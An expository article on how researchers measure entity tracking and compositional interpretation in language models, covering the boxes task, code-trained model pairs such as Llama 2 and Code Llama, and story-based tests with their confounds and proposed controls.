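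COGS, a well-known test of this kind, has models translate sentences into logical formulas. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a formula with an eating event, an eater (the hedgehog) and a thing eaten (the cake). A model might learn a verb from sentences like "Emma gave the cake to Noah" and then have to interpret "Emma gave Noah the cake". *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that in the original COGS study, transformers (the networks behind today's language models) scored 96–99% on familiar combinations but only 16–35% on new ones. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) lists later methods that are nearly perfect on such tests, though they rely on extra training data or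 on architectures that nobody has shown to work more widely.

Kim and Schuster cite two works as evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in this ability. One is *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin, Gupta and Berant, 2022), but its main experiments use T5 and BART rather than GPT models. The other is a Twitter thread by Ben Bogin about GPT-3's performance on COVR-10, an artificial dataset. The direct evidence for a difference between the two GPT models therefore seems to come from the thread.

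Bogin and colleagues trained four models to turn questions into small programs. For example, a question about how many grey square cats are looking at a mouse becomes a program that finds the cats, filters them by colour and shape, checks what they are looking at and counts them. None of the test programs appeared in training. The four models were either all right or all wrong on 75–87% of the test items, depending on the dataset. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 16–57%. An item's difficulty therefore depends mostly on the item and the training data, and much less on the particular model.

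Bogin and colleagues proposed that an item is hard if its program contains a small piece of structure that did not appear in training and is unlike anything that did. One test program joins two conditions with "or", and the second condition checks that a dog exists. In the training programs, "exists" never appeared directly under "or". All four models wrote the program correctly up to that point and then made an error. Given one item that most of the models solved and one that most of them failed, the best version of the rule ranks the failed item as harder 78–93% of the time, depending on the dataset.

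They also used the rule to make tests harder. On COVR, average accuracy was 94.6% when they held out whole program templates at random, but 19.7% when they held out a piece of structure and everything similar to it. When they left about half of the similar pieces in the training data, accuracy was 92.6%. Small gaps in training can produce large failures of interpretation. A model that has seen more kinds of sentence or program could therefore interpret many more new combinations without getting any better at updating. This makes the rival explanation plausible, since GPT-3.5 had trained on a lot of code and GPT-3 on very little.

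It is less clear whether a difference on COVR would carry over to boxes. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (2022) reports that Codex, a GPT model trained on code, reached high accuracy on COVR-10 even with randomly chosen examples. The paper attributes this to the dataset's artificial language and small vocabulary. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) compared how 18 tests of compositional generalisation rank six modelling approaches, because a dataset's design may affect the conclusions people draw from it.

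### Does interpretation explain the boxes scores?

The variants can't show whether the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comes from how well each model reads the operations, because Kim and Schuster did not test GPT-3 on any of them. They tested text-davinci-003 on AltForms, MoveContents and AmbiRef, and GPT-4 on the last two. The results rule out some shortcuts, which helps explain why the newer models succeed.

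There is some reason to doubt that difficulty with compositional interpretation caused the whole gap. "Put the car into Box 1" is much simpler than the nested questions in COVR, and a training set covering a large part of the web surely contains many sentences like it. Yet GPT-3 was mostly wrong about changed boxes even after one operation. If accuracy is c × t, where c is the chance of interpreting an operation correctly and t the chance of updating correctly, c would have to be close to zero for interpretation alone to explain this. Difficulty with unusual sentence structures wouldn't make c that low. A failure to treat the operations as relevant at all might, but that is a different problem from compositional interpretation. The rival explanation is more convincing for smaller gaps, such as that between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where both models clearly use the operations.

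Fagnou and colleagues provide evidence that updating alone can limit scores. They describe the boxes task as two steps, understanding each sentence and then reasoning about the sentences together. An ordinary transformer needs at least log₂(n + 1) layers to follow a chain of n changes, because each layer at most doubles the length of chain it can follow. By this count, 31 changes need five layers. They built a two-layer model with a standard first layer and a second layer that can follow a chain of any length. They tested it on a harder version of the task, with up to 31 operations, in which every move has the form "move the contents". The standard two-layer model gave the contents of all the boxes correctly 58.8% of the time, and the modified one 99.1%. A standard model with five layers reached 97.0%.

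Both two-layer models processed the same sentences through the same kind of first layer, so the improvement most likely came from updating. But the layers trained together, so the new second layer could have changed what the first one learned. A shortage of layers also doesn't explain GPT-3's failure, since GPT-3 has 96. Still, unlike the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, the experiment changes one component and measures the effect.

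In the MoveContents and AmbiRef variants, a model also has to work out what "the contents" or "the guitar" refers to. When Kim and Schuster trained T5 on these variants, its accuracy dropped slightly, and almost all of its errors were on items that required interpreting such phrases. One possible explanation is that T5 tracks well but has trouble with references, since it was nearly perfect on the basic version, where every object has a name.

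The same errors could also mean that T5 never tracked what was in each box. If it had learned to look up each object's last mention, it would be nearly perfect on the basic version but would have no record of what Box 2 contained when an instruction moved "the contents". It would appear to misinterpret the instruction because it lacked the current world state. In these variants, a model needs that state to interpret the sentence, so c depends on earlier updates and no one can measure it separately from t. The variants that best block the last-mention rule are therefore the least useful for telling interpretation from tracking.

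### A proposed control

Kim and Schuster did not include items that need interpretation but no updating. The following proposal for such a control uses invented numbers.

The easiest way to match the sentences and the length is to keep the text of each item and change only the question. The new question should depend on what each operation means, but not on whether one operation undoes another. Asking which objects were ever in Box 6 would not test whether a model knows the difference between "put" and "remove". An object can be removed only from a box that contains it, so every object the text mentions together with Box 6 was in the box at some point, and a model could answer correctly by listing them all.

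A better control question is which objects the operations took out of Box 6. In the item with the glass, the knife and the guitar, the answer is the glass. To answer correctly, a model has to understand that moving the glass from Box 6 takes it out, while moving the guitar to Box 6 does not. It can ignore the opening description and the order of the operations. Half of the control questions should ask which objects the operations put in, since a model might understand one direction and not the other. Researchers should also choose items where the control answer and the tracking answer contain the same number of objects, because empty boxes seem to have strongly affected Llama's scores.

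Suppose a weaker model scores 0.90 on the control and 0.05 on tracking, and a stronger one scores 0.92 and 0.70. Differences in reading could then explain very little of the tracking gap. If the weaker model scored 0.10 on the control, poor reading could explain the gap, but so could a habit of copying the opening description. Its wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that copies would answer "the glass and the knife", while one that confuses the directions would answer "the guitar".

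A good score on the control would be more informative than a bad one, because the control still requires a model to collect objects from several sentences and interpret a new question. The control works only for the basic version, because in MoveContents a model can't identify which objects left Box 2 without working out what was in it.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* includes items that come close to this control. In one example, the instruction is to remove a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3, so the contents of Box 3 should not change. Models often left the hat out of Box 3 anyway, which the researchers trace to a flaw in how models handle removal. These items are an imperfect test of interpretation because the instruction rests on a false assumption, and a careful reader might decide that the writer meant the hat in Box 3.

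Another test could keep the updates but make the sentences trivial to read, for instance by writing "car: 1 → 3" when the car moves from Box 1 to Box 3. This would suit some comparisons, but not one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because the notation resembles code and would favour GPT-3.5, which had trained on more code.

OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, so nobody can run the control on the two models whose results raised the question. Researchers would have to use open models, preferably pairs with the same architecture and nearly the same training.

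## Comparing models trained with and without extra code

Several companies have released open models that form such pairs. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2, then continued training it on computer code and released the result as Code Llama. The two models have the same architecture and shared the same training until the extra training began. If Code Llama does better on the boxes task, the extra training is almost certainly the reason.

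The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 was much less controlled. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on code, but it had also trained some versions with human feedback, and it did not disclose the models' sizes. Kim and Schuster found good evidence that human feedback did not explain GPT-3.5's better performance. Code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model trained without it, still outperformed every version of GPT-3 they tested. However, only the GPT-3.5 models were trained on code, so anything else OpenAI changed between the two series could also have produced the gap.

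### The 2024 comparisons

In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) repeated the comparison with open models. They gave the basic version of the boxes task to Llama 2 and Code Llama in three sizes, to DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, and to Gemma and CodeGemma. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further on code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after that training. The last column averages the scores for different numbers of operations, weighted by the number of items.

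| Model | Boxes with no operations | Boxes with one or more operations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.5 → 90.9 | 5.8 → 11.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.1 → 95.7 | 17.9 → 40.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.0 → 99.4 | 49.2 → 59.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 71.8 → 97.2 | 6.5 → 38.4 |
| Gemma | 95.8 → 91.3 | 24.0 → 30.2 |
| Random baseline | 41.1 | 14.1 |

Code training clearly helped the two larger Llama models and DeepSeek. It did much less for Gemma and Llama 2 7B (7 billion parameters). Llama 2 7B stayed below the random baseline on changed boxes even after the extra training, so there is no sign that it tracked anything. Kim and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of code both matter. DeepSeek-Coder trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 500 billion for Code Llama 7B.

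The first column complicates the conclusion that code training improves tracking. In three of the five pairs, code training raised accuracy on untouched boxes by 19 to 25 points, even though a model can answer those questions by copying the description. It must therefore have improved something other than tracking, perhaps copying or following the examples in the prompt. For Llama 2 7B, questions about untouched boxes account for about 60% of the rise in the overall score. The 70B pair is the most informative because both models were almost perfect on untouched boxes, yet code training still added ten points on the other boxes. A general improvement in copying can't easily explain that gain.

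Formatting also had a large effect. Many models departed from the required answer format or left out boxes, so Kim and colleagues used software that allowed only answers of the right form. This raised the overall score of Llama 2 70B by about seven points, from 55.0% to 62.1%. Under the same constraint, Code Llama 70B, which had extra training on code, scored about eight points higher, at 69.8%.

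These pairs also lack a control for the amount of training. Code Llama had more training than Llama 2, and more training of any kind might have helped. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) make this criticism of such comparisons in general in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, and add that such comparisons do not show how the effect depends on the amount of code. A third model, with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, would show how much of the gain requires code.

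### Mathematics, alignment and a misleading average

If code helps because it is highly structured, mathematics might help too. Prakash and colleagues reported in 2024 that FLoat, a version of the original Llama 7B trained further on arithmetic, did better than its base model on a simplified boxes task. Kim and colleagues then tested both models on the full version.

| Items | Llama 7B | FLoat 7B |
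|---|---|---|
| All items | 28.67 | 27.55 |
| No operations | 97.93 | 89.33 |
| One or more operations | 4.34 | 5.85 |

Arithmetic training seems to have made the model slightly worse overall, although it made it slightly better on the items with operations. The overall score fell because about a quarter of the items have no operations, and FLoat lost almost nine points on those. Similarly, Llama 7B beats the random baseline overall, by 29% to 21%, but does far worse than the baseline on changed boxes.

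Some items with operations are still easy. Llama 7B was right 0.7% of the time after one operation but 10.5% after two, probably because it was copying the initial description. Copying always fails after one operation but can succeed after two, because the second may undo the first. Neither model's score is good evidence of tracking, so the small difference between them hardly matters.

Further training on maths did not help consistently. Mistral fell from about 28% to 20% on changed boxes after training on solutions to maths problems. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B trained further on maths, scored 47.9%, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. DeepSeek-Math scored about three points higher than DeepSeek-Coder, the model it was built on.

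It would be wrong to conclude from this that code is better than mathematics for tracking. Kim and colleagues list several confounders:

- **Amount of data.** The set of mathematics problems used for Mistral was about a hundred times smaller than Code Llama's code data. DeepSeek-Math had a more comparable 120 billion tokens of mathematics.
- **Format.** FLoat and the Mistral model learned from instructions paired with answers, while Llemma and DeepSeek-Math learned from ordinary mathematical text. Some of the data was also synthetic and some was not.
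- **Earlier code training.** Both models that learned from ordinary mathematical text had already trained on a lot of code. Mathematics may have added little because code had already provided the same benefit.

The last two can't be separated with these models, because the format of the mathematics always varied with earlier code training. A model trained on ordinary mathematical text without the extra code would have helped, but Kim and colleagues did not have one.

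They also examined alignment tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and hold useful conversations. It consistently helped the base models, especially the smaller ones. Results for code models were mixed. DeepSeek-Coder got worse, but Code Llama 70B Instruct, which had both code training and alignment tuning, was the best model overall and scored 64.9% on boxes with one or more operations.

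At the smallest size, alignment tuning helped more than training on extra code. Llama 2 7B Chat scored about 25% on changed boxes, compared with 11% for Code Llama 7B. Part of this gap could come from the prompt, since the researchers tried two formats for the aligned models and kept the better one. But if a model does much better after learning to follow instructions, its earlier failures may have been due more to the demands of the test than to poor entity tracking. The developers also used different alignment methods and data, so it is hard to say why only some models benefited.

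### Why a clean experiment would still leave the question open

Suppose someone trained two models from scratch, identically except that only one saw code, and that model did better at tracking boxes. This would establish that code raised the score, but not which ability it improved. Code might help a model interpret sentences, update the contents of boxes, or both. Statisticians call this a question of *mediation*, that is, of which intermediate variable a cause acts through to produce its effect.

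After one operation, Llama 2 70B scored 72% and Code Llama 70B scored 77%. If accuracy is the chance of interpreting an operation correctly times the chance of updating correctly, Llama 2's score could reflect 0.90 for interpretation and 0.80 for updating. Training on extra code could then have raised interpretation to 0.96 or updating to 0.85, and either change alone would give roughly Code Llama's score. The gap grows to 19 points after four operations, but longer items can't separate the two abilities either.

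A third possibility is that training on code may make models better at finding things earlier in a text. This is hard to rule out because Kim and colleagues used only the basic version of the task, which a model can solve by finding the last sentence that mentions each object. Code could also help only with tests that read like programs, rather than with tracking itself. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* raises this possibility and reports tracking in Pythia 410M, a small model trained mostly on natural language.

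### Code also improves some kinds of interpretation

Kim and Schuster's rival explanation can account for the effect of code only if training on code improves compositional interpretation. Petty and colleagues found that it does, at least on some tests.

The researchers trained models with 374 million parameters from scratch on mixtures of web text and code. In one series, every model saw 132 billion tokens in total, and code replaced between 0% and 90% of the text. In the other, every model saw 132 billion tokens of text, and the researchers added increasing amounts of code, up to half the data. Controls for the second series received additional text instead of code. The researchers trained five models for each mixture to distinguish the effect of code from ordinary variation between training runs.

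They then trained the models further on tests of compositional generalisation, including COGS and a variant of it with simpler logical formulas. Models trained on more code generally did better on new combinations. The improvement was largest on the harder items of the variant, where a familiar structure appears in a new position. For example, a model that has only seen phrases like "on the mat" describe the object of a sentence may have to interpret one that describes the subject. A straight line fitted to the results rises by about 15 to 17 points as the share of code goes from 0% to 100%. The models with added code also beat the controls with extra text on these items, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

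Logical formulas look like code, so Petty and colleagues also considered whether training on code had raised the scores by making the models better at writing formulas, without improving their understanding of the sentences. They checked whether the parentheses in each answer balanced and found that code made little difference. They conclude that the models had learned more about which word fills which role. Balanced parentheses are a crude measure of well-formed output, but the check makes it unlikely that the scores rose simply because more of the formulas were well formed.

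Code made performance worse on a third test, in which the models had to turn active English sentences into passive ones, so the answers were in English too. Accuracy fell as the share of code rose, even when the amount of text stayed the same. Code also lowered scores on some tests of word meaning and general knowledge, although it helped with arithmetic.

It isn't obvious which of these tests is closest to the boxes task. The answers in the boxes task are in English, like those in the passive test. But turning a sentence into the passive is mostly a matter of rearranging it, whereas COGS requires a model to work out who did what to whom. Understanding "Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4" requires something similar. Code could therefore still have raised the boxes scores partly by improving interpretation, as the rival explanation holds. We don't know whether it did, because Petty and colleagues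 did not test tracking and used much smaller models than Llama 2 7B.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives some support to the view that training on code improves state tracking. It describes models with 4.2 billion parameters, trained from scratch on web text with different shares replaced by Python. On bAbI, a set of toy question-answering tasks that the paper treats as a test of state tracking, all five models trained without code scored zero. The average score was 12.5 at the lowest share of code and 24.6 at the highest. The average on the other language tasks hardly changed until code made up more than half the data.

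If code had greatly improved reading in general, those other scores should probably have risen too. But the tasks behind them may not require much compositional interpretation, so this argument is only suggestive. The score of exactly zero also suggests that the models without code may have been unable to answer in the expected form. The gain was less clear with different web text that already contained some code, as we would expect if a small amount of code provides much of the benefit.

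### Which part of code helps?

Kim and Schuster suggested that training on code helps models learn to track entities because a programmer has to follow the values of variables. One way to test this idea is to damage particular features of the code in the training data and see whether the benefit disappears.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained the models on sets of 120,000 instructions and answers, some in ordinary language and some in code. Some versions of the code had no spaces, meaningless variable names or misleading comments. Others replaced the programs with pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in English.

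Changing the structure of the code did more harm than changing names and comments, especially for mathematics and programming. Yet pseudocode and flowcharts, which count as structural changes, often worked as well as real code outside programming tasks. The general finding about structure is hard to interpret because the term covers both removing the spaces from a program and rewriting it as a clear diagram. Steps written in English generally helped least, even though they describe the same procedure in the same order. This counts somewhat against the idea that models benefit mainly from practice at following a procedure.

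None of this tests Kim and Schuster's suggestion directly. Waheed and colleagues did not measure entity tracking, and renaming variables consistently, as they did, does not affect how a program's state changes. A better test would train models on either normal programs or programs of the same length and appearance in which no variable ever changes its value, and then compare the models' entity tracking.

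### An example of measuring two paths

A study of a different kind of training shows how researchers can investigate mediation, and that doing so can undermine a plausible explanation. Some researchers briefly train a model on artificial sequences, such as brackets that open and close in complicated patterns, before ordinary training. This tends to improve its later performance on language tasks. The usual explanation was that the brackets teach the model something about grammar, because sentences also have nested parts.

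Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this with models of up to 7 billion parameters. They first confirmed that bracket training helps. It raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training data. Models that spent the same number of preliminary steps on ordinary text gained almost nothing, so the artificial sequences mattered. The comparison of Llama 2 with Code Llama lacks this control.

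Yamaguchi and colleagues then measured both candidate abilities. Models got better at judging which of two sentences is grammatical in 9 of the 12 combinations, but the average gain was larger than its variation during training in only one. They got better at repeating a list from earlier in the text in all 12, and by more than that variation in 7. Training on an artificial task without any grammar worked about as well as training on the brackets. Another artificial task, which required a model to remove repeated symbols, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points and made the model much worse at repeating lists. The researchers conclude that the artificial training works by improving retrieval over long distances.

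The evidence against grammar as the cause of the benchmark gains is stronger than the evidence for retrieval. In one long run, the model with bracket training ended up 15.5 points worse at judging grammar but still gained 1.6 points on the benchmarks. However, it was also very slightly worse at repeating the list by then. Retrieval and benchmark scores mostly improved together, but this would happen whether retrieval caused the gains or some third ability improved both.

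### What to measure on a pair of models

No study described here measured both tracking and compositional interpretation on the same set of models trained on different amounts of code. A study could do this with the tests already described. The control proposed for the boxes task asks which objects the operations took out of a box, so it measures interpretation with very little updating. The repeated list measures retrieval. The MoveContents variant blocks the last-mention shortcut because some of its operations don't name the objects.

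| Measurement | If code improves interpretation | If code improves updating | If code improves retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects left the box | Rises | Stays about the same | May rise |
| Basic boxes items | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Items that move unnamed contents | May rise | Rises | Rises little |
| Repeating an earlier list | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | Rises |

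If both models in a pair had equally high control scores and differed only in their tracking scores, a difference in interpretation would be an unlikely explanation. If the model trained with extra code had higher control and tracking scores, the result would be ambiguous, because the code could have improved interpretation and tracking separately. Researchers would then need to change interpretation directly.

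Researchers could train Llama 2 70B on exercises in sentence meaning that contain no sequences of changes, until it matches Code Llama 70B on the control. If its score on changed boxes then rises from 49% to about 59%, Code Llama's score, better interpretation would be enough to produce the whole gap, although the exercises might have accidentally taught some updating. If the score stays near 49%, code must have helped mainly in some other way. The 70B pair suits this experiment best because both models already answer almost perfectly when nothing has happened to the box.

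## Stories instead of lists: changing what else the task demands

The comparisons between models trained with and without extra code used the same test. Researchers can also give one model different versions of a test that require the same ability but differ in their other demands. If the score changes, part of the original score reflected those other demands.

The boxes task demands more than entity tracking. In the version that Kim and colleagues used, a model has to write out the contents of all seven boxes in a fixed format, and the text reads more like a set of instructions than a story. A small model might track the objects well and still fail because of these other demands. A higher score on a test with fewer of them would reveal this hidden ability only if the test still required tracking.

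### Demanding formats and small models

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether demanding tests also miss what language models can do, and whether they lower the scores of weak models more than strong ones.

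They gave 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four tasks, each in an easier and a harder format. One task was to predict the last word of a passage. In the easier format, they measured the probability the model gave to the right word after the passage. In the harder one, they put the passage inside a question about which word was most likely to come next, and measured the probability of the same word as an answer. To test grammar, they either compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence or asked the model which was correct. In the other two tasks, which tested reasoning, the model either chose between given answers or wrote its own.

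Models usually did better with the easier format, and the gap between formats tended to shrink as models got larger. It also shrank as one model, OLMo 7B, was trained. But for Pythia, a family of small open models, the gap on the reasoning tasks was about the same at every size. On one of those tasks, which used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the effect of size on the gap was not statistically significant.

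Guessing could produce some of this pattern. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers. It scores 10% when it has to write them, but 55% when it can choose between two options and guesses whenever it doesn't know. A model that knows 80% scores 80% and 90%. The gap is 45 points for the weaker model and 10 for the stronger one, even though both models can show everything they know in either format. Hu and Frank compared odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) instead of percentages, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the easier format multiplies the weaker model's odds by 11 and the stronger model's by 2.25.

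The word prediction result avoids this difficulty because both formats measure the probability of the same word. It is also statistically the clearest of the four results, so it is the best evidence that a demanding format can hide what a small model has learned.

### Following objects through a story

In August 2026 Karolina Drożdż and Micha Heilbron applied this idea to entity tracking in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They wrote a program that generates short stories about someone tidying a room. Here is an invented story in the same style.

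> Nora started tidying her room. She put a stamp into the box. Then she saw a comb in the drawer. She moved the comb to the bag, where she found a ticket, and put the ticket into the box. She looked at the clock.

The stories have five levels of complexity. At level one, a single object goes into a single place. At level two, it moves once more. Nora's story is at level four, with three objects and three places, and level five has four of each.

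The researchers tested each story in two ways. In the free-answer version, a model or a person gives an object's location. In the other version, where chance accuracy is 50%, people choose between two options, while the researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to two continuations. For the comb, these could be "Later, Nora took the comb from the bag and put it into the box" and "Later, Nora took the comb from the box and put it into the drawer". The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the first.

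Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 people, who took levels one to four. They also tested Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters), OLMo 2 models (1 to 32 billion), and two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

| Who or what took the test | Free answers | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| People, level one | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| People, level four | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| People, average | 75.3% | 79.3% |
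| Pythia 70M | Not analysed | 53.5% |
| Pythia 12B | Not analysed | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B, tuned to follow instructions | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B, tuned to follow instructions | 93.5% | Not stated |

The two largest models were nearly perfect at every level. Drożdż and Heilbron report that Pythia reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters, far below the 7 to 13 billion at which Kim and colleagues found clear tracking in models trained on a lot of code. They suggest that the procedural demands of the boxes task may explain the higher threshold.

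Random guessing would score 50% on average, so someone who knew the answer to 59% of the items and guessed the rest would score about 79%, the human average. Pythia 70M's 53.5% is hardly above chance. With 550 items, random guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% about one time in ten. The paper says that all the base models showed substantial tracking, but Pythia 70M, the smallest, probably showed none.

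Training OLMo 2 to follow instructions raised its free-answer scores by up to 52.4 points but not its scores on the probability measure. This is good evidence that much of what the free-answer test measured was the ability to answer questions. The Llama 2 results on the boxes task also fit this interpretation, since tuning for conversation helped the smallest model more than training on extra code did.

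On the probability measure, instruction tuning lowered the 1B model's score from 88.5% to 78.0%, but this does not show that the model became worse at tracking. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether 17 instruction-tuned models put stress on the right word. For instance, "ANNA broke the vase" is a better answer to "Who broke the vase?" than "Anna broke the VASE". Probabilities worked better than direct questions for small models, but direct questions worked much better for several larger ones. Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely use capitals or italics for emphasis unless asked, so the probabilities partly reflect style. When he marked the stress with random symbols instead, performance fell more on the probability measure than on direct questions. A model tuned for conversation may similarly be poor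 at predicting how a story about tidying should continue, even if it tracks where everything is.

### Could a model pass without tracking?

A model might answer that a key is in a drawer because keys often are. Drożdż and Heilbron tested this by replacing the objects. In some stories the character tidied away a "kel" or a "pothlard", and in others a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that on the original stories, although the models assigned the new stories far lower probabilities. This is convincing evidence that the models didn't rely on associations between objects and places.

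It does not exclude rules that work for any noun. The simplest is the last-mention rule that also solves the basic boxes task. Here it means naming the last place mentioned with the object. Nora's comb appears with the drawer and then with the bag, so the answer is the bag. This rule gets all 22 example stories printed in the paper right. It is also easier to apply here than in the boxes task, because a question about one object requires a single search, while a question about what a box holds requires a search for every object that might be in it.

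The researchers did control for one kind of recency effect, that readers might remember recent objects better. They varied whether the question concerned an object from early or late in the story, and this did not significantly affect people's accuracy. But this control cannot detect a model that looks up the last place named with an object, because such a model would do equally well on early and late objects.

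The control is also weaker than it looks against an even simpler rule, naming the last place in the whole story. In the printed stories at level four, the first and third objects end up in the same place, as the stamp and the ticket do in Nora's room. The rule therefore gives the right answer for the first and third objects and the wrong one for the second, so accuracy would not rise steadily from early objects to late ones. The table counts the types of story at each level, with types defined by which object the question is about.

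| Level | Types of story | The last place in the story is the answer | The wrong continuation starts from a place where the object had been |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Five | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 11 | 6 | 2 |

People answered eight items of each type at levels one and two, and four of each type at levels three and four. If the printed examples are typical, the crude rule would be right on 28 of the 36 main items that each person answered, or 78%, which is close to the human averages. This similarity neither shows nor rules out that people used the rule. Their errors at level one, where only one place is mentioned, suggest that they also made other kinds of mistakes.

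The last column points to a bigger problem with the probability measure. In nine of the eleven printed pairs, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place where it has never been. Three of these places do not appear in the story. A model can reject such a continuation by linking objects to places (which researchers call *binding*), without knowing which place came last. If it guessed on the other two pairs, it would score about 91%. If the program draws the wrong place at random from the other three, the expected score is about 88%.

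A model that ignored the order of events could have done about as well as Pythia 12B, which scored 89.6%. The near-perfect scores of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 are better evidence of entity tracking, since binding alone would produce lower scores. But these models could still have answered with the last place named with the object.

As in the basic boxes task, that rule follows the order of events but never combines one change with another. It would fail on a sentence such as "She emptied the box into the drawer", just as it fails on the MoveContents variant of the boxes task. Researchers could also make every wrong continuation start from the object's previous place, or report the existing scores separately for items whose wrong continuation already does.

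The two continuations also differ in where the object goes next, so their total probabilities depend on more than where it is now. Two simple checks would help. When Pasternak scored his sentences again without the context, larger models still did slightly better than chance, which revealed a bias in his items. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, scored models before any training, when an unbiased test should give chance results. On a test of what objects look like, they scored 49–51%, as expected. If an untrained model scored well above 50% on the stories, something other than tracking would have to be favouring the correct continuations.

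### Were people and models taking the same test?

The claim that models outperform people needs more caution than the comparison among models. People had 40 seconds to read a story and then 15 seconds to read the question and answer it. They seem to have answered from memory, while the models could refer back to every word. At level one, people got about one free answer in eight wrong, even though the only object had gone into the only place and stayed there. Inattention, the time limit or the answer format must have caused many of those errors, and presumably caused errors at level four too.

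Mismatched conditions have also led researchers to underestimate models. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which people outperformed models on complicated sentences after receiving training and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better.

Some features of the story study put the models at a disadvantage. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded participants who scored below 50% on a task, which raised the human average, and they gave the models an extra level that people did not take. The fairest reading is that large models answer these questions more accurately than people do under time pressure. A comparison of tracking ability would at least let people see the story while they answered.

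### What made the small models look better?

The story study changed several things about the boxes task at once. It used narratives instead of instructions, included fewer places, asked about one object instead of all the boxes, and had models choose between two continuations instead of writing an answer. Any of these changes could explain why smaller models did well. The answer format is a strong candidate because the Pythia models performed at or below chance on free answers about the same stories. But the easier question could matter just as much, and there is no separate evidence that the narrative style helped.

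To find out, researchers could give the same models both kinds of text in both formats, with the same question. If Pythia 410M did well on boxes when it only had to choose between two continuations, the format would explain the earlier failures. If it did well only on the stories, even with the same number of objects and moves, the style of the text would be the better explanation.

In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) ran something close to one part of this experiment. They trained models with 58 to 705 million parameters on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or a mixture that included conversation and speech to children, then tested them on box items that required selecting the right continuation. The models trained on the encyclopaedia did better on boxes in 18 of 20 comparisons, while those trained on the mixture did better on grammar in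 all 20. A model can therefore improve on boxes while getting worse at judging grammar, although judging grammar is not the same as interpreting what a sentence means.

Vaira and colleagues also show that such scores are unstable in small models. For one type of model, the encyclopaedia was ahead by 13.7 points in one training run and behind by 7.4 in another with a different random seed. Showing that tracking begins at a particular size would require several training runs at each size, but the story study used one existing model per size.

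### Supplying the other abilities

Making a test easier in every respect but one is a more direct way to isolate an ability. Sinha and colleagues did this in the running-total experiments described earlier, in response to claims that models which fail at long puzzles cannot reason. A long task requires a plan, knowledge and the ability to carry the plan out, and a failure could come from any of these. So they supplied all the necessary knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the word given at each turn, and the model only had to carry the plan out.

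Even this was hard for models that answered without reasoning first. Within 15 turns, fewer than half of Qwen3-32B's attempts were still free of errors. Poor planning can't explain this, because the task required no planning. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would leave half the attempts free of errors at turn 15, and that is well below the model's nearly perfect accuracy on the first turn.

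The researchers measured the demands that remained, including the answer format and the growing length of the conversation. Models broke the format in at most about one answer in ten, except for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote its working inside the space reserved for the answer. When the researchers replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, the largest models were almost perfect even at turn 100, so length alone did not cause those models' failures.

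Looking up numbers and adding them were both easy for the models when tested separately. To test the effect of keeping a total, the researchers also gave the models each number directly, so that they only had to add it to the running total. Accuracy still declined slowly, so keeping a total causes some difficulty by itself. But the models did much better than on the full task, even though they hardly ever failed at lookup alone. Looking up numbers and keeping a total therefore seem to interfere with each other, contrary to the assumption of pure insertion.

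In another experiment, the researchers gave all the words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning before answering, no model managed more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the task, since the same kind of model can succeed when it reasons first.

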